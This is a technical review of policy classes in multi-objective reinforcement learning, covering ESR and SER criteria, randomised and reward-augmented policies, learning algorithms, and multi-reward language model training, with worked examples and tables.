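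Mertens and colleagues are right that the daily and monthly utilities favour different schedules. But keeping everyone at a monthly dose of 400 scores only 1.5 on the monthly utility, so the ESR algorithm missed a better schedule by its own criterion. The combined search also missed a better schedule, since matching workers to tasks by skill beats leaving the least skilled worker on the most toxic task. So the contrast between the ESR and SER schedules probably reflects how well each algorithm searched more than what each criterion requires. The experiment also didn't compare agents with and without memory.

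In principle, optimizing the combined criterion requires memory and possibly a coin. Suppose the employer averages each quantity over many months before multiplying. The product then depends on five expected values: the daily utility, the monthly utility and the three workers' doses. Each of these is an ordinary sum of rewards if the state includes the day and the doses so far, so a policy that randomizes based on this larger state is enough.

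Mertens and colleagues leave out a fourth kind of harm, which comes from exposure over about 90 days, or three runs of the monthly schedule. A utility of the average over a few runs lies between ESR, which applies the utility to each run separately, and SER, which in effect applies it to the average over infinitely many. Remembering earlier runs can then help, even if there is nothing to remember within a single run.

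In the single-choice problem, each run ends with (9, 0) or (0, 9). If the smaller-of-two utility is applied to the average of several runs, an agent that remembers its previous choice can alternate and get 4.5 after any even number of runs. An agent that flips a fair coin in each run has an expected utility of 2.25 over two runs, because half the time it makes the same choice twice and gets 0. Its expected utility rises to 3.39 over ten runs and 4.14 over a hundred. The gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs. So for a user who will run a policy a few dozen times, a coin flip that looks optimal under SER can still be noticeably worse than remembering the previous choice.

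### The simplest policy for each setting

For each setting, the table gives a simple class of policy that is enough when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent may randomise. "Equal discounting" means all objectives share one discount factor.

| Setting | Sufficient class of policy |
| --- | --- |
| One reward, discounted | Deterministic stationary |
| Weighted sum of objectives, equal discounting | Deterministic stationary |
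| Utility of each step's reward, discounted | Deterministic stationary |
| SER or any point on the Pareto front, equal discounting | Stationary randomised, or a mixture of deterministic stationary policies |
| ESR with a known utility, runs of fixed length | Deterministic, based on the state, the accrued reward and the time step |
| Utility of the average over a fixed number of such runs | Deterministic, with the accrued reward carried over from run to run |
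| Expected long-run averages, one recurring set of states under every stationary policy | Stationary randomised |
| Expected long-run averages in general | Randomised, with one bit of memory that the agent may update at random |
| Probability of meeting long-run targets | History-dependent, possibly with unlimited memory; stationary randomised for slightly lower targets |
| Weighted sum, unequal discount factors | Deterministic and time-dependent, stationary after finitely many steps |
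| Pareto front, unequal discount factors | Randomised and time-dependent at first, deterministic stationary later |
| Chance of meeting a deadline together with average time | Mixture of deterministic policies that keep track of the time used |
| Daily, monthly and long-term utilities combined | Randomised, based on the state, the accrued reward and the time step |

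## How are such policies computed and learned, and what do experiments show?

A planner who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can find the best policy for average returns (SER) by solving a single optimisation problem. Learning such a policy from experience is harder, because the usual method, Q-learning, picks one action in each state and evaluates it without regard to the rest of the policy.

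### Optimising over visit counts

Under SER, a planner can choose the discounted visit counts first and then derive the policy from them. The value vector and the flow equations are both linear in these counts, so maximising a concave utility means maximising a concave function over a convex polytope, and standard solvers find the global maximum. For the smaller-of-two utility, a linear program is enough. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) adds one variable $c$ and maximises it, while requiring the value of every objective to be at least $c$.

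The worker's problem is small enough to solve by hand. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the discounted counts for carrying on, retiring and being retired. With a discount factor of 0.9, the flow equations are

$$x + y = 1 + 0.9x, \qquad z = 0.9\,(y+z),$$

which give $y = 1 - 0.1x$ and $z = 9y = 9 - 0.9x$. Income is $x$ and leisure is $z$. As $x$ grows, income rises and leisure falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at $x = 9/1.9 \approx 4.74$. Then $y$ is about 0.53, and the worker should retire each year with probability $y/(x+y)$, which is exactly 10%. The best deterministic plan, retiring after six years, has a utility of 4.69.

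Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the variables of the dual include a weight $w$ on income and $1-w$ on leisure. For any such weights, the smaller of the two values is at most their weighted average, which in turn is at most the best weighted sum that any policy attains:

$$\min(V_1, V_2) \le wV_1 + (1-w)V_2 \le \max\bigl(10w,\ 9(1-w)\bigr).$$

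The two numbers on the right are the weighted sums for never retiring and retiring at once. Each choice of $w$ gives an upper bound on the worker's utility. Equal weights give a bound of 5. The lowest bound is 4.74, at $w = 9/19$ (about 0.47), where the two fixed rules tie. The coin-flip policy achieves this bound, so no policy does better.

Park and colleagues prove that the highest achievable weighted return is always a convex, piecewise-linear function of the weights. When the best policy must randomize, this function reaches its minimum at weights where several deterministic policies tie. They point out that, because of this tie, the weights alone don't determine the policy. The worker's action probabilities come from the visit counts instead.

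The same method works for the generalised Gini welfare function, which *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses to measure fairness. This function sorts the objectives by value and gives the largest weight to the worst. With weights of 2 and 1, the vector (3, 1) scores 5 and (2, 3) scores 7. The score is the smallest weighted sum over all ways of assigning the weights to the objectives, so it also leads to a linear program. The larger-of-two utility isn't concave, but the planner can easily maximise it by optimising each objective separately and keeping the better result.

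### Why picking the best-looking action fails

Q-learning estimates a Q-value, the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the current policy. With one reward, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A common extension to several rewards stores a vector of Q-values for each action, and the agent takes the action whose vector has the highest utility.

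This rule never outputs a coin, and it can also abandon one that works. In White's one-state problem, suppose that the agent already flips a fair coin between the first two actions, for a value vector of (15, 15). The Q-vectors of the three actions are then

$$(16.5,\ 13.5), \qquad (13.5,\ 16.5), \qquad (14.5,\ 14.5).$$

Under the smaller-of-two utility, the third action looks best, so the agent switches to it. The agent's value vector falls to (10, 10), and the Q-vectors become (12, 9), (9, 12) and (10, 10). The third action still looks best, so the agent stays with the one fixed rule that the coin dominates.

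The second problem arises even for users who want a deterministic policy. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* presents it in a two-step problem called Space Traders. A ship takes cargo from planet A to planet B and has to return with the payment. It can use one of three routes in each direction:

| Route | Outward: success, average time | Return: success, average time |
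| --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect | 100%, 12 | 100%, 10 |
| Direct (pirates) | 90%, 5.5 | 90%, 7.9 |
| Teleport | 85%, 0 | 85%, 0 |

The user wants the shortest average time with an overall success rate of at least 88%. The best deterministic policy is to go out directly and return indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and has an average time of 14.5, since only 90% of ships make the return trip.

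A vector Q-learner instead learns to take the indirect route out and the direct route back. At planet B, the direct route has a 90% chance of success, which is above the 88% threshold, and it is faster than the indirect one, so the agent plans to return directly. It must then take the indirect route out to keep the overall success rate above the threshold. The resulting policy has the same 90% success rate as the best policy but a longer time of 19.9, so the best policy dominates it.

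The agent goes wrong at planet B because it considers only the ships that get there and ignores those the pirates have already caught, which also count towards the user's average. Adding the accrued reward to the state doesn't help, because the agent gets its reward for success only at the end, so every ship that reaches B has an accrued success of zero.

The paper traces this difficulty to work on planning by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati (2007). In their example, a first action costs 1 and leads to one branch with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8. The plan must succeed at least 60% of the time. On the likelier branch, the only useful option costs 30 and succeeds 75% of the time. On the rarer branch, one option costs 50 and always succeeds, while another costs 10 and succeeds half the time. An agent that applies the 60% requirement to each branch separately chooses the option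 that costs 50, for an average total cost of 35. Choosing the option that costs 10 lowers the average total to 27, and the plan still succeeds 70% of the time overall. To see that this option is good enough, the agent has to know what it would do on the other branch and how likely that branch is.

If the user allows stochastic policies, Space Traders has a better solution. The agent teleports out with probability 0.8, otherwise takes the indirect route out, and always returns by the indirect route. Its probability of success is exactly 88%, and its average time is 11.2.

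### How often learners found the best route

Ding and colleagues tested four ways of learning the best deterministic policy for Space Traders. They ran each method 20 times, for 20,000 episodes per run, first with a constant learning rate and then with one that fell to zero. The preprint of their paper gives these counts of how often the final policy was the best one:

| Method | Constant rate | Falling rate |
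| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard vector Q-learning | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Penalty for failure | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Statistics about other runs | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Choice among complete policies | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Standard Q-learning behaved as the theory predicts. Reducing noise with a falling learning rate made it choose the dominated policy consistently, in all 20 runs.

The second method changes the rewards to give −1 on the success objective whenever a ship is lost, which makes the equivalent threshold 0.76. An agent that went out directly now arrives at B with an expected accrued success of −0.1, which reflects the risk it took. The direct route back would bring the total to 0.7, below the threshold, so the agent correctly returns indirectly. But this depends on the layout of the problem. When Ding and colleagues added a state that delayed the loss of the ship, the accrued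 success at B no longer reflected the risk, and none of the runs found the best policy.

The third method, MOSS, tracks how often the agent visits each state and the reward it receives in episodes that miss that state. It evaluates an action by its effect on the average over all episodes. This is the right quantity, but MOSS estimates it from episodes that include exploratory actions. In a variant where the agent should take the indirect route first, exploration lowered its estimated chance of reaching B. This made the direct route back seem too risky, and MOSS failed in all 20 runs. An estimate below about 98% is enough to cause this error.

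The fourth method chooses one of the nine deterministic policies at the start of each run and follows it to the end, in order to remove local choices and leave noise as the only source of error. With a falling learning rate, it found the best policy in all but one run across all the variants. It isn't practical for larger problems, since a problem with 10 states and three actions in each already has 59,049 deterministic policies.

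With a constant learning rate of 0.01, noise caused even this method to fail in six of 20 runs. By a rough calculation, the typical error in an estimated success rate of 90% is about two percentage points, which is also the margin by which the best policy exceeds the threshold. In one run, a policy with a true success rate of 81% twice looked acceptable by chance. With a weighted sum, a small error in the estimates can cause only a small loss of utility, but with a threshold, it can lead the agent to a policy that the user would reject.

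Ding and colleagues also mention K-learning (Vincent, 2024), which usually finds the best policy in problems like this one. It conditions each choice on the entire run so far, so the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues conclude that Q-learning on vectors may be unsuitable for nonlinear utilities under SER when transitions are random. The experiments support this for threshold utilities in very small problems. Larger problems would probably be harder because neural networks add further errors.

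### Learning the whole policy at once

Policy-gradient methods avoid local choices by adjusting all the action probabilities in the direction that most increases the utility. By the chain rule, this direction is

$$\nabla u(\mathbf{V}) = \sum_i \frac{\partial u}{\partial V_i}\, \nabla V_i .$$

At each moment, the agent improves a weighted sum of the objectives, whose weights are the slopes of the utility at the current value vector. If the utility is the product of two objectives and the value vector is (20, 10), the weights are 10 and 20, so the agent shifts towards the second objective. In White's problem, it settles at (15, 15), where the weights are equal.

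*Divide and Conquer* credits Reymond and colleagues with a policy-gradient theorem for general nonlinear utilities, and notes that some efficient methods are guaranteed to reach the global optimum for concave utilities of the average return. In practice, these methods may not produce a stochastic policy. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Röpke and others that policy gradients with nonlinear utilities typically drifted towards deterministic policies during learning.

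Another approach, steering, goes back to Mannor and Shimkin (2004). The agent learns several base policies, tracks its average reward so far, and switches to whichever base policy moves that average towards a target. Suppose the target in White's problem is an average reward of (1, 2) per step. The agent takes the first action when its average on the first objective is below 1, and the second action otherwise. If it starts with the first action, it then takes the second three times, the first once and the second once, which brings the average to exactly (1, 2). The total reward never differs from its target by more than 2 on either objective, so the error in the average is at most 2 divided by the number of steps.

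Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017), in *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, developed two such methods, w-steering and Q-steering. Both performed substantially better than fixed deterministic rules, and Q-steering did significantly better than w-steering when the agent didn't know which states it would keep returning to. Vamplew and colleagues also let a person move the target during learning, and applied Q-steering to a battery in a home with solar panels. Steering suits tasks like this one, where the agent can correct an imbalance later, but it can't help the worker, who has no chance to do so after retiring.

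### Making the coin the unique best choice

A weighted sum can't single out a point on a flat face of the Pareto front because all the policies there tie. One remedy is to add a strictly concave term, which breaks the tie in favour of a policy that randomises with particular probabilities. Mertens and colleagues credit Lu and colleagues (2022) with using concave terms in this way to reach the points between deterministic policies.

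A common choice for this term is entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. If the agent receives a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of its action probabilities at every step, its best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(Q(s,a)/\alpha\bigr),$$

where $Q$ is the Q-value for the weighted sum, including future bonuses. In White's problem with equal weights, Park and colleagues find that the first two actions each have probability

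$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{-1/(2\alpha)}} .$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent takes each of the first two actions 49.8% of the time and the third only 0.3% of the time. The value vector is (14.98, 14.98), almost the ideal (15, 15). At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent takes the third action 16% of the time, which is wasteful.

The bonus also makes the result change gradually with the weights. Without it, a weight of 0.51 on the first objective gives (30, 0). With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same weight gives about (19.3, 10.6). A smaller bonus lets the policy come closer to the true front but makes it more sensitive to the weights.

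Park and colleagues use this bonus in a learning algorithm for the smaller-of-several utility. It repeats two steps:

1. Improve the Q-values for the current weights, including the entropy bonus.
2. Try slightly different weights on copies of the Q-network, fit a line to the results, and move the weights in the direction that lowers the ceiling on utility.

The second step tends to put more weight on whichever objective is doing worst. A good estimate of the direction required about 20 copies.

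In one experiment, an agent collected items in a maze containing one item of the first type and three of the second. Using the algorithm, it collected an average of 0.96 items of the first type and 2.88 of the second. An agent trained on the average of the two rewards collected 0.76 and 2.56, and one trained to maximise the expected minimum within each run collected 0.64 and 0.60. The last agent learned slowly because its estimated utility stayed at zero until it happened to find both types in one run.

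In a traffic-light simulation, the four objectives were the waiting times on four roads, expressed as negative returns. The worst road's return was −1,455 with the new algorithm, −1,837 with the expected minimum and −2,397 with the average. The algorithm put weights of 0.43 and 0.30 on the busy northern and southern roads, and 0.15 and 0.12 on the other two.

These results show that adjusting the weights helps, but they provide little evidence about the value of randomness. In the maze, a single policy can collect everything, so the Pareto front is one point, which a policy can reach without randomizing. The traffic experiment didn't include a deterministic version of the same algorithm for comparison.

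Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, replace the weighted sum with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. In White's problem the ideal point is (30, 30), the best value on each objective separately. With equal weights, the best policy has the value vector (15, 15). If shortfalls on the first objective count double, the best policy has the value vector (20, 10), where both weighted shortfalls are 20. The user can therefore choose a point on the flat face by setting the weights.

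Qiu and colleagues learn stochastic policies by alternately updating the policy and a set of intermediate weights. They prove that the number of episodes needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. In a second version, the agent explores the environment once and can then compute a policy for any preferences.

### A weight that changes during training

When a user sets a target for one objective, as in Space Traders, a standard approach is to put a price on missing it and adjust the price during training. This price is called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent maximises

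$$-\text{time} + \lambda \times \text{success},$$

and after each round of learning the trainer updates the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\,(0.88 - \text{success rate}),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The price rises when the agent fails too often and falls when it is safer than necessary. (It also stops at zero if it would otherwise become negative.)

Suppose that the agent finds the best policy for the current price in every round. Below a price of 90, the best policy near that price is to teleport out and return indirectly, which succeeds 85% of the time and takes 8.5. Above 90, it is to go indirectly both ways, which always succeeds and takes 22. At exactly 90 the two tie. With $\eta = 10$ and a starting price of 89, training goes as follows:

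| Round | Price | Outward route | Success rate | Change in price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89.0 | teleport | 85% | +0.3 |
| 2 | 89.3 | teleport | 85% | +0.3 |
| 3 | 89.6 | teleport | 85% | +0.3 |
| 4 | 89.9 | teleport | 85% | +0.3 |
| 5 | 90.2 | indirect | 100% | −1.2 |

The price then returns to 89 and the cycle repeats, so the agent never settles on one policy. If training stops after one of the first four rounds, the final policy misses the target, and if it stops after the fifth, the policy is almost twice as slow as it needs to be. But averaged over a whole cycle, the agent succeeds 88% of the time and its average time is 11.2, exactly the optimum for policies that may randomize.

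The average meets the target for a simple reason. After $T$ rounds, the price has changed by $\eta$ times the sum of all the shortfalls, so

$$\text{average shortfall} = \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\, T}.$$

If the price stays within a fixed range, the right-hand side shrinks to zero. (If the price sometimes stops at zero, the average shortfall is at most this large.)

To use the average, the trainer has to save the policies from different rounds and run them as a mixture policy. Averaging their action probabilities would also work here, but only because the two policies are identical in every state except the starting one.

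An entropy bonus can make the final policy itself converge. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability of teleporting falls smoothly as the Lagrange multiplier rises. The multiplier settles at about 89.1, where the agent teleports out 80% of the time and meets the target without any averaging. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the same step size of 10 is too large, so each update overshoots and the policy keeps swinging. A smaller bonus distorts the objective less but requires smaller steps, and therefore longer training. Park and colleagues prove more generally that, with the bonus, the upper bound on utility is a smooth function of the weights and the best policy follows directly from the best weights.

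### Learning with the accrued reward

Under ESR, the agent needs to know its accrued reward rather than randomize its actions. Actor-critic methods train an actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how good the results will be. Reymond and colleagues applied this approach to nonlinear utilities in 2023, and Vamplew and Foale list their work among the methods based on augmented states.

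For ESR, a critic that predicts only the average future reward isn't enough. Suppose utility is the smaller component of the total reward, and the agent has accrued (2, 2) and will next receive (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance. The average total is (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, but every run ends with a utility of 2. The critic has to estimate the expected utility or the distribution of future rewards.

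For planning with a known model, Peng, Tian and Fain prove an approximation guarantee for ESR when the utility is smooth and the number of objectives is fixed. Their algorithm rounds the accrued reward to keep the augmented problem manageable.

Learned policies that depend on accrued reward have a practical drawback that Vamplew and Foale say others had overlooked. The agent must keep measuring rewards for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary agent needs them only while it is learning. Measuring rewards is easy in a video game, but a robot may have trained with thermal cameras and motion-capture equipment that its users don't have.

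A model that predicts the rewards can replace the measurements, but then the agent should also train with the predictions. Vamplew and Foale show this by adding a safe route, with a total reward of (3, 3), to their two-step example. An agent that observes its rewards should still take the original route, where its utility, the smaller of the two totals, is 4. An agent that relies on a reward model gets an average utility of only 2 on that route. If it trains with the model from the start, it therefore learns to take the safe route, for a utility of 3.

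*Divide and Conquer* also uses memory instead of randomization, but for users who care about average returns and want a deterministic policy. Its method, IPRO, repeatedly runs a single-objective learner to look for a policy that beats a given reference point on every objective. If the learner finds one, IPRO adds it to the front and rules out everything it dominates. If not, IPRO rules out the region above the reference point. If each objective has a range of 30 and the user accepts an error of 1, this takes at most 59 runs for two objectives and 2,611 for three. The guarantee assumes that the learner is always correct, which a neural network may not be, so IPRO can revise earlier conclusions that later results contradict.

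### Comparing the classes directly

Few experiments compare classes of policy within one family of algorithms. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* does so with three versions of a Q-learning method that maximises the generalised Gini welfare function. The first learns stationary deterministic policies, the second adds the accrued reward to the state, and the third also makes the policy stochastic.

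The tasks were to protect two endangered species, one of which eats the other, to gather three kinds of resources, and to advertise seven products. One of the measures was hypervolume, the volume of the region between a poor reference point and the front that the agent found. A larger hypervolume means a better set of trade-offs. The results are averages over five runs:

| Task | Stationary | With accrued reward | With accrued reward and randomness |
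| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species (×10⁴) | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 2.91 ± 0.20 |
| Resources (×10⁵) | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 24.40 ± 2.22 |
| Advertising (×10⁹) | 10.45 ± 2.40 | 10.51 ± 2.42 | 10.62 ± 2.45 |

The order is the same in all three tasks, and the paper also reports the highest welfare scores for the third version. But in advertising, the differences are tiny compared with the spread between runs. In the species task, the accrued reward alone made little difference, and most of the improvement came with randomness.

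It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the larger class of policies. In the resource task, the state already included the number of each resource collected, so the accrued reward added little information. The gain there may come from how the second version uses past rewards to compute utility. The third version changes both the learning update and the way the agent chooses actions.

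The experiment also doesn't test a randomised policy without accrued reward. This test would be the most informative, because the paper defines welfare on average returns with a shared discount factor, and for this criterion a stationary randomised policy can match any policy with memory. If randomness alone did worse than randomness with accrued reward, the cause would therefore have to be the learning algorithm. The paper's propositions don't establish whether accrued reward improves on randomness alone, since they prove only that the larger policy classes do at least as well as the smaller ones.

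## What does this mean for agents trained on several goals?

Most reinforcement learning systems learn from a single number, so a designer with several goals usually combines them into one reward before training. If a weighted sum expresses what the designer wants, this loses nothing, and a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is enough. No single reward can represent the other ways of ranking policies by their average returns. Policies that randomise or remember past rewards are the alternatives, but they create their own problems in deployment and testing.

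### What a single reward can express

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when one reward can replace several. The reward must be Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action, and it must rank all stationary policies in the same order as the user does. The whole order matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate prove that if the user ranks policies by their value vectors, such a reward exists only when the ranking matches that of a weighted sum of the vectors' entries.

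White's one-state problem shows why, even with only the actions that give rewards (3, 0) and (0, 3). With a discount factor of 0.9, a user who wants to maximize the smaller of the two average totals scores "always the first" and "always the second" at 0, and choosing between them by a fair coin flip at each step at 15. To match the equal scores of the first two policies, a single reward must be the same for both actions. But then every policy has the same total, including the coin flip that this user prefers.

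The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected return under a single reward $R$ is linear in its visit counts. Policies with the same value vector tie in the user's ranking, so they must have the same return under $R$. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, one can shift its counts slightly in any direction the flow equations allow. Any such shift that leaves all the objectives unchanged must also leave the return under $R$ unchanged. By linear algebra, this is possible only if that return is a weighted sum of the objectives, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

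The theorem rules out many common objectives. No single reward can rank policies by their smaller average, unless the same objective has the smaller average under every policy. (Skalse and Abate overlook another exception, in which all the objectives rank the policies in the same order.) A single reward also cannot express the preferences of the user in Space Traders, who wanted the fastest policy that met a target for success.

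Skalse and Abate explain the theorem intuitively by suggesting that maximising the smaller average return may require a non-stationary policy. If one action gives reward only on the first objective and another only on the second, they write, the best choice may depend on how much of each the agent already has. But they take the minimum of expected discounted returns with a shared discount factor (SER), so a stationary policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 is enough in this example. If each action gives a reward of 1 on its own objective and the discount factor is 0.9, the two expected returns always add up to 10. The stationary policy achieves (5, 5), and no policy with memory can raise the smaller return above 5.

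The theorem is still correct, but memory isn't the reason for it. Even a reward that depended on the entire history couldn't reproduce this ranking. The user prefers the mixture policy to each of the policies in it, but the mixture's expected reward would be the average of theirs, so it couldn't be higher than all of them.

Their intuition does fit users who judge each run separately (ESR) or who rule out coin flips. It also fits another theorem in the same paper, which concerns a single reward and an agent that dislikes risk. If two rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order by return, and the discount factor is at least one half, then one return must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A designer therefore can't make an agent cautious by finding a per-step reward whose return is, say, the logarithm of the original return, so the agent needs to know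 the reward it has accrued.

(Skalse and Abate leave open whether the limit on the discount factor is necessary. Some limit is. At a discount factor of 0.2, three actions that pay 0, 1 and 2 rank all sequences in the same order as three actions that pay 0, 1 and 3, because the first step at which two sequences differ always decides.)

A designer who cares only about the best policy needs just a reward that makes that policy optimal. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some reward exactly when it consists of all the policies that choose from a fixed list of allowed actions in each state. A reward can therefore make a deterministic policy the only optimum, but a stochastic policy can be optimal only alongside others. In rock-paper-scissors, any reward that makes equal probabilities optimal also makes "always rock" optimal. The fair coin in White's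 problem ties with two fixed rules under equal weights for the same reason.

Skalse and Abate suggest training directly on a nonlinear function of the averages instead. As a smooth substitute for the smallest average, they propose

$$\frac{\sum_i J_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}},$$

where $J_i$ is the expected return on objective $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how closely the formula follows the minimum. This has an awkward side effect. With $\alpha = 1$, the vector (1, 2) scores 1.27 and (1, 5) scores only 1.07, so an agent might turn down a free improvement. The formula $-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}$ also approximates the minimum, and it always rises when an objective improves.

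### Rewards after deployment

An agent that acts on its accrued reward needs a reward signal for as long as it operates. Vamplew and Foale add that the reward sensors may fail while the state sensors still work, so the agent can observe its state but can't follow its policy. An agent trained in a simulator may have a similar problem if its rewards came from internal variables that the real machine doesn't expose.

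A learned reward model can replace the measurements, but the agent may then need to train with the model too. In the two-step example with an added safe route worth 3, the risky original route is worth 4 to an agent that observes its rewards but only 2 to one that relies on a model. The agent that relies on a model should therefore take the safe route.

The drop from 4 to 2 comes from the first step of the risky route, which gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance. The model predicts the correct average, (2, 2), but no run produces that reward. An agent trained on true rewards has never encountered an accrued reward of (2, 2) at this point, so its next choice may be arbitrary. Even a careful choice would be wrong half the time, because the prediction doesn't show which reward the agent received.

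More training data for the reward model wouldn't help, since the prediction is already right on average. An accurate model loses nothing if the agent's observations determine the reward, which a designer can check before deployment. An unreliable sensor may also be good enough. If it works in a fraction $q$ of runs, and the agent learns whether it works only after choosing a route, the risky route is worth $4q + 2(1-q)$, which is more than 3 when the sensor works more than half the time.

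Vamplew and Foale also suggest borrowing methods from problems where an agent has extra information during training. One such method first trains a policy with the extra information, then uses that policy to derive another that works without the information. Plain imitation would fail in this example because the imitator would copy the risky route and then have to guess.

Nonlinear utilities don't always require a policy that depends on accrued reward. If the objectives share a discount factor, a user who cares only about the average return on each objective can use a stationary randomised policy instead.

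### Testing a policy that randomises or remembers

Vamplew and Foale discuss deployment rather than testing. Testing raises related problems, but this is an inference from how these policies work, not an experimental finding.

In any one run, a mixture policy can look as if it pursues only one objective. In White's problem, for example, an even mixture of the first two rules produces either (30, 0) or (0, 30). Ten runs of that mixture will almost certainly show both behaviours, but if a mixture uses one of its policies only 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing that policy at least once. These figures assume that the agent picks a policy at random again for each run. A tester who fixes the random seed to make the results reproducible may see the same policy every time.

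A mixture is much easier to test if the developer discloses its parts, because the tester can then examine each deterministic policy separately and check the odds of the draw. Randomization at every step is easier to detect from outside than a mixture, because a single long run contains many random choices.

The tester also has to calculate the right score, which depends, as Vamplew and colleagues point out, on whether the user cares about average outcomes or about each episode. For the even mixture, a tester who applies the smaller-of-two utility to each run will get 0. A tester who averages the totals first and then applies the utility will get close to the true 15 only with many runs. With ten runs, chance imbalances lower the expected score to 11.3.

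Testers need to try a history-dependent policy from many histories. The agent that gathered fish and wood should leave the river with five steps left if it already has two fish, but keep fishing if it has none. A test that always starts at the river with no fish would never reveal the first behaviour. If the policy takes accrued reward as an explicit input, the tester can set that input to a wide range of values, including ones that never occurred in training. Testing is harder if a neural network stores its own summary of the past, because the tester may have to replay whole histories to produce that summary.

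Holding an agent accountable for its decisions requires good records. To check a single decision by a deterministic policy on augmented states, an investigator needs a record of the state, the accrued reward and sometimes the time. For a mixture policy, the investigator also needs a record of the initial draw. Without that record, a person who got a bad outcome can't tell whether the agent followed a fair procedure or favoured the other objective.

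### Language models with several rewards

Developers often train language models to be helpful, harmless and brief at the same time. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, describe generating a response as an MDP. The state is the prompt and the response so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The rewards arrive only when the response is complete.

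Such a model already has the randomness and the access to history that a simple policy may lack, because it draws each token at random from a probability distribution and its state contains the full history of the response. It doesn't need to track accrued reward within a response, because there is none until the end. However, training may not give it the right probabilities.

Agents with several goals are usually trained on a weighted sum of their rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, report that existing methods generally add up the rewards and train on the total. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, also describe weighted sums as widely used, often with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround, but objects that it depends on the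 scales of the rewards and that conflicting objectives interfere with each other during training.

Methods that steer the average reward vector towards a target set have stronger theoretical support, but *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that widely deployed training pipelines don't use them. The guarantees for these methods assume a convex target set and exact best responses, and a neural network can't be relied on to provide either.

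Some developers use a nonlinear rule to score each response. Liu and colleagues describe training where a response earns the reward for an easy objective, such as brevity, only if it scores well enough on a harder one, such as correctness. This is ESR, with each response treated as a run. It doesn't conflict with the theorem of Skalse and Abate, because the resulting ranking depends on more than averages. Suppose two models are each correct half the time and brief half the time, but the first is brief only when it is correct and the second only when it is wrong. Their averages are the same, but only the first model earns the reward for brevity.

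### Randomness from the starting model

The penalty for moving away from the starting model makes the best policy stochastic whether or not anyone wants a coin. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, and $R(y)$ the weighted sum of that response's rewards. The trainer maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative for each response to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1:

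$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that this optimum is unique and gives every option some probability if the starting model does. The penalty therefore breaks ties, as the entropy bonus did in White's problem, but it favours options the starting model was already more likely to choose. Those preferences may be unrelated to the user's utility.

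Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with rewards (1, 0) and B with rewards (0, 1), and the starting model chooses A 75% of the time. The trained model then chooses A with these probabilities:

| Weight on the first reward | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 29% | almost 0% |
| 0.49 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.51 | 79% | 96% |
| 0.60 | 96% | almost 100% |

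With equal weights, the average rewards are (0.75, 0.25) regardless of the penalty's strength. A user who wants to maximize the smaller average would prefer (0.5, 0.5). At $\beta = 0.1$, the trainer can achieve this with a weight of about 0.445 on the first reward, but has to find that weight by calculation or trial and error.

The table also shows that a response can keep some probability and still almost never appear. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself drives a model towards a narrow set of outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this, so it needs careful tuning. With a weak penalty, a small difference in reward is enough to make a response extremely rare. An operator can also remove the randomness by having the model always pick its most likely next token.

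### Do weighted sums miss trade-offs in language models?

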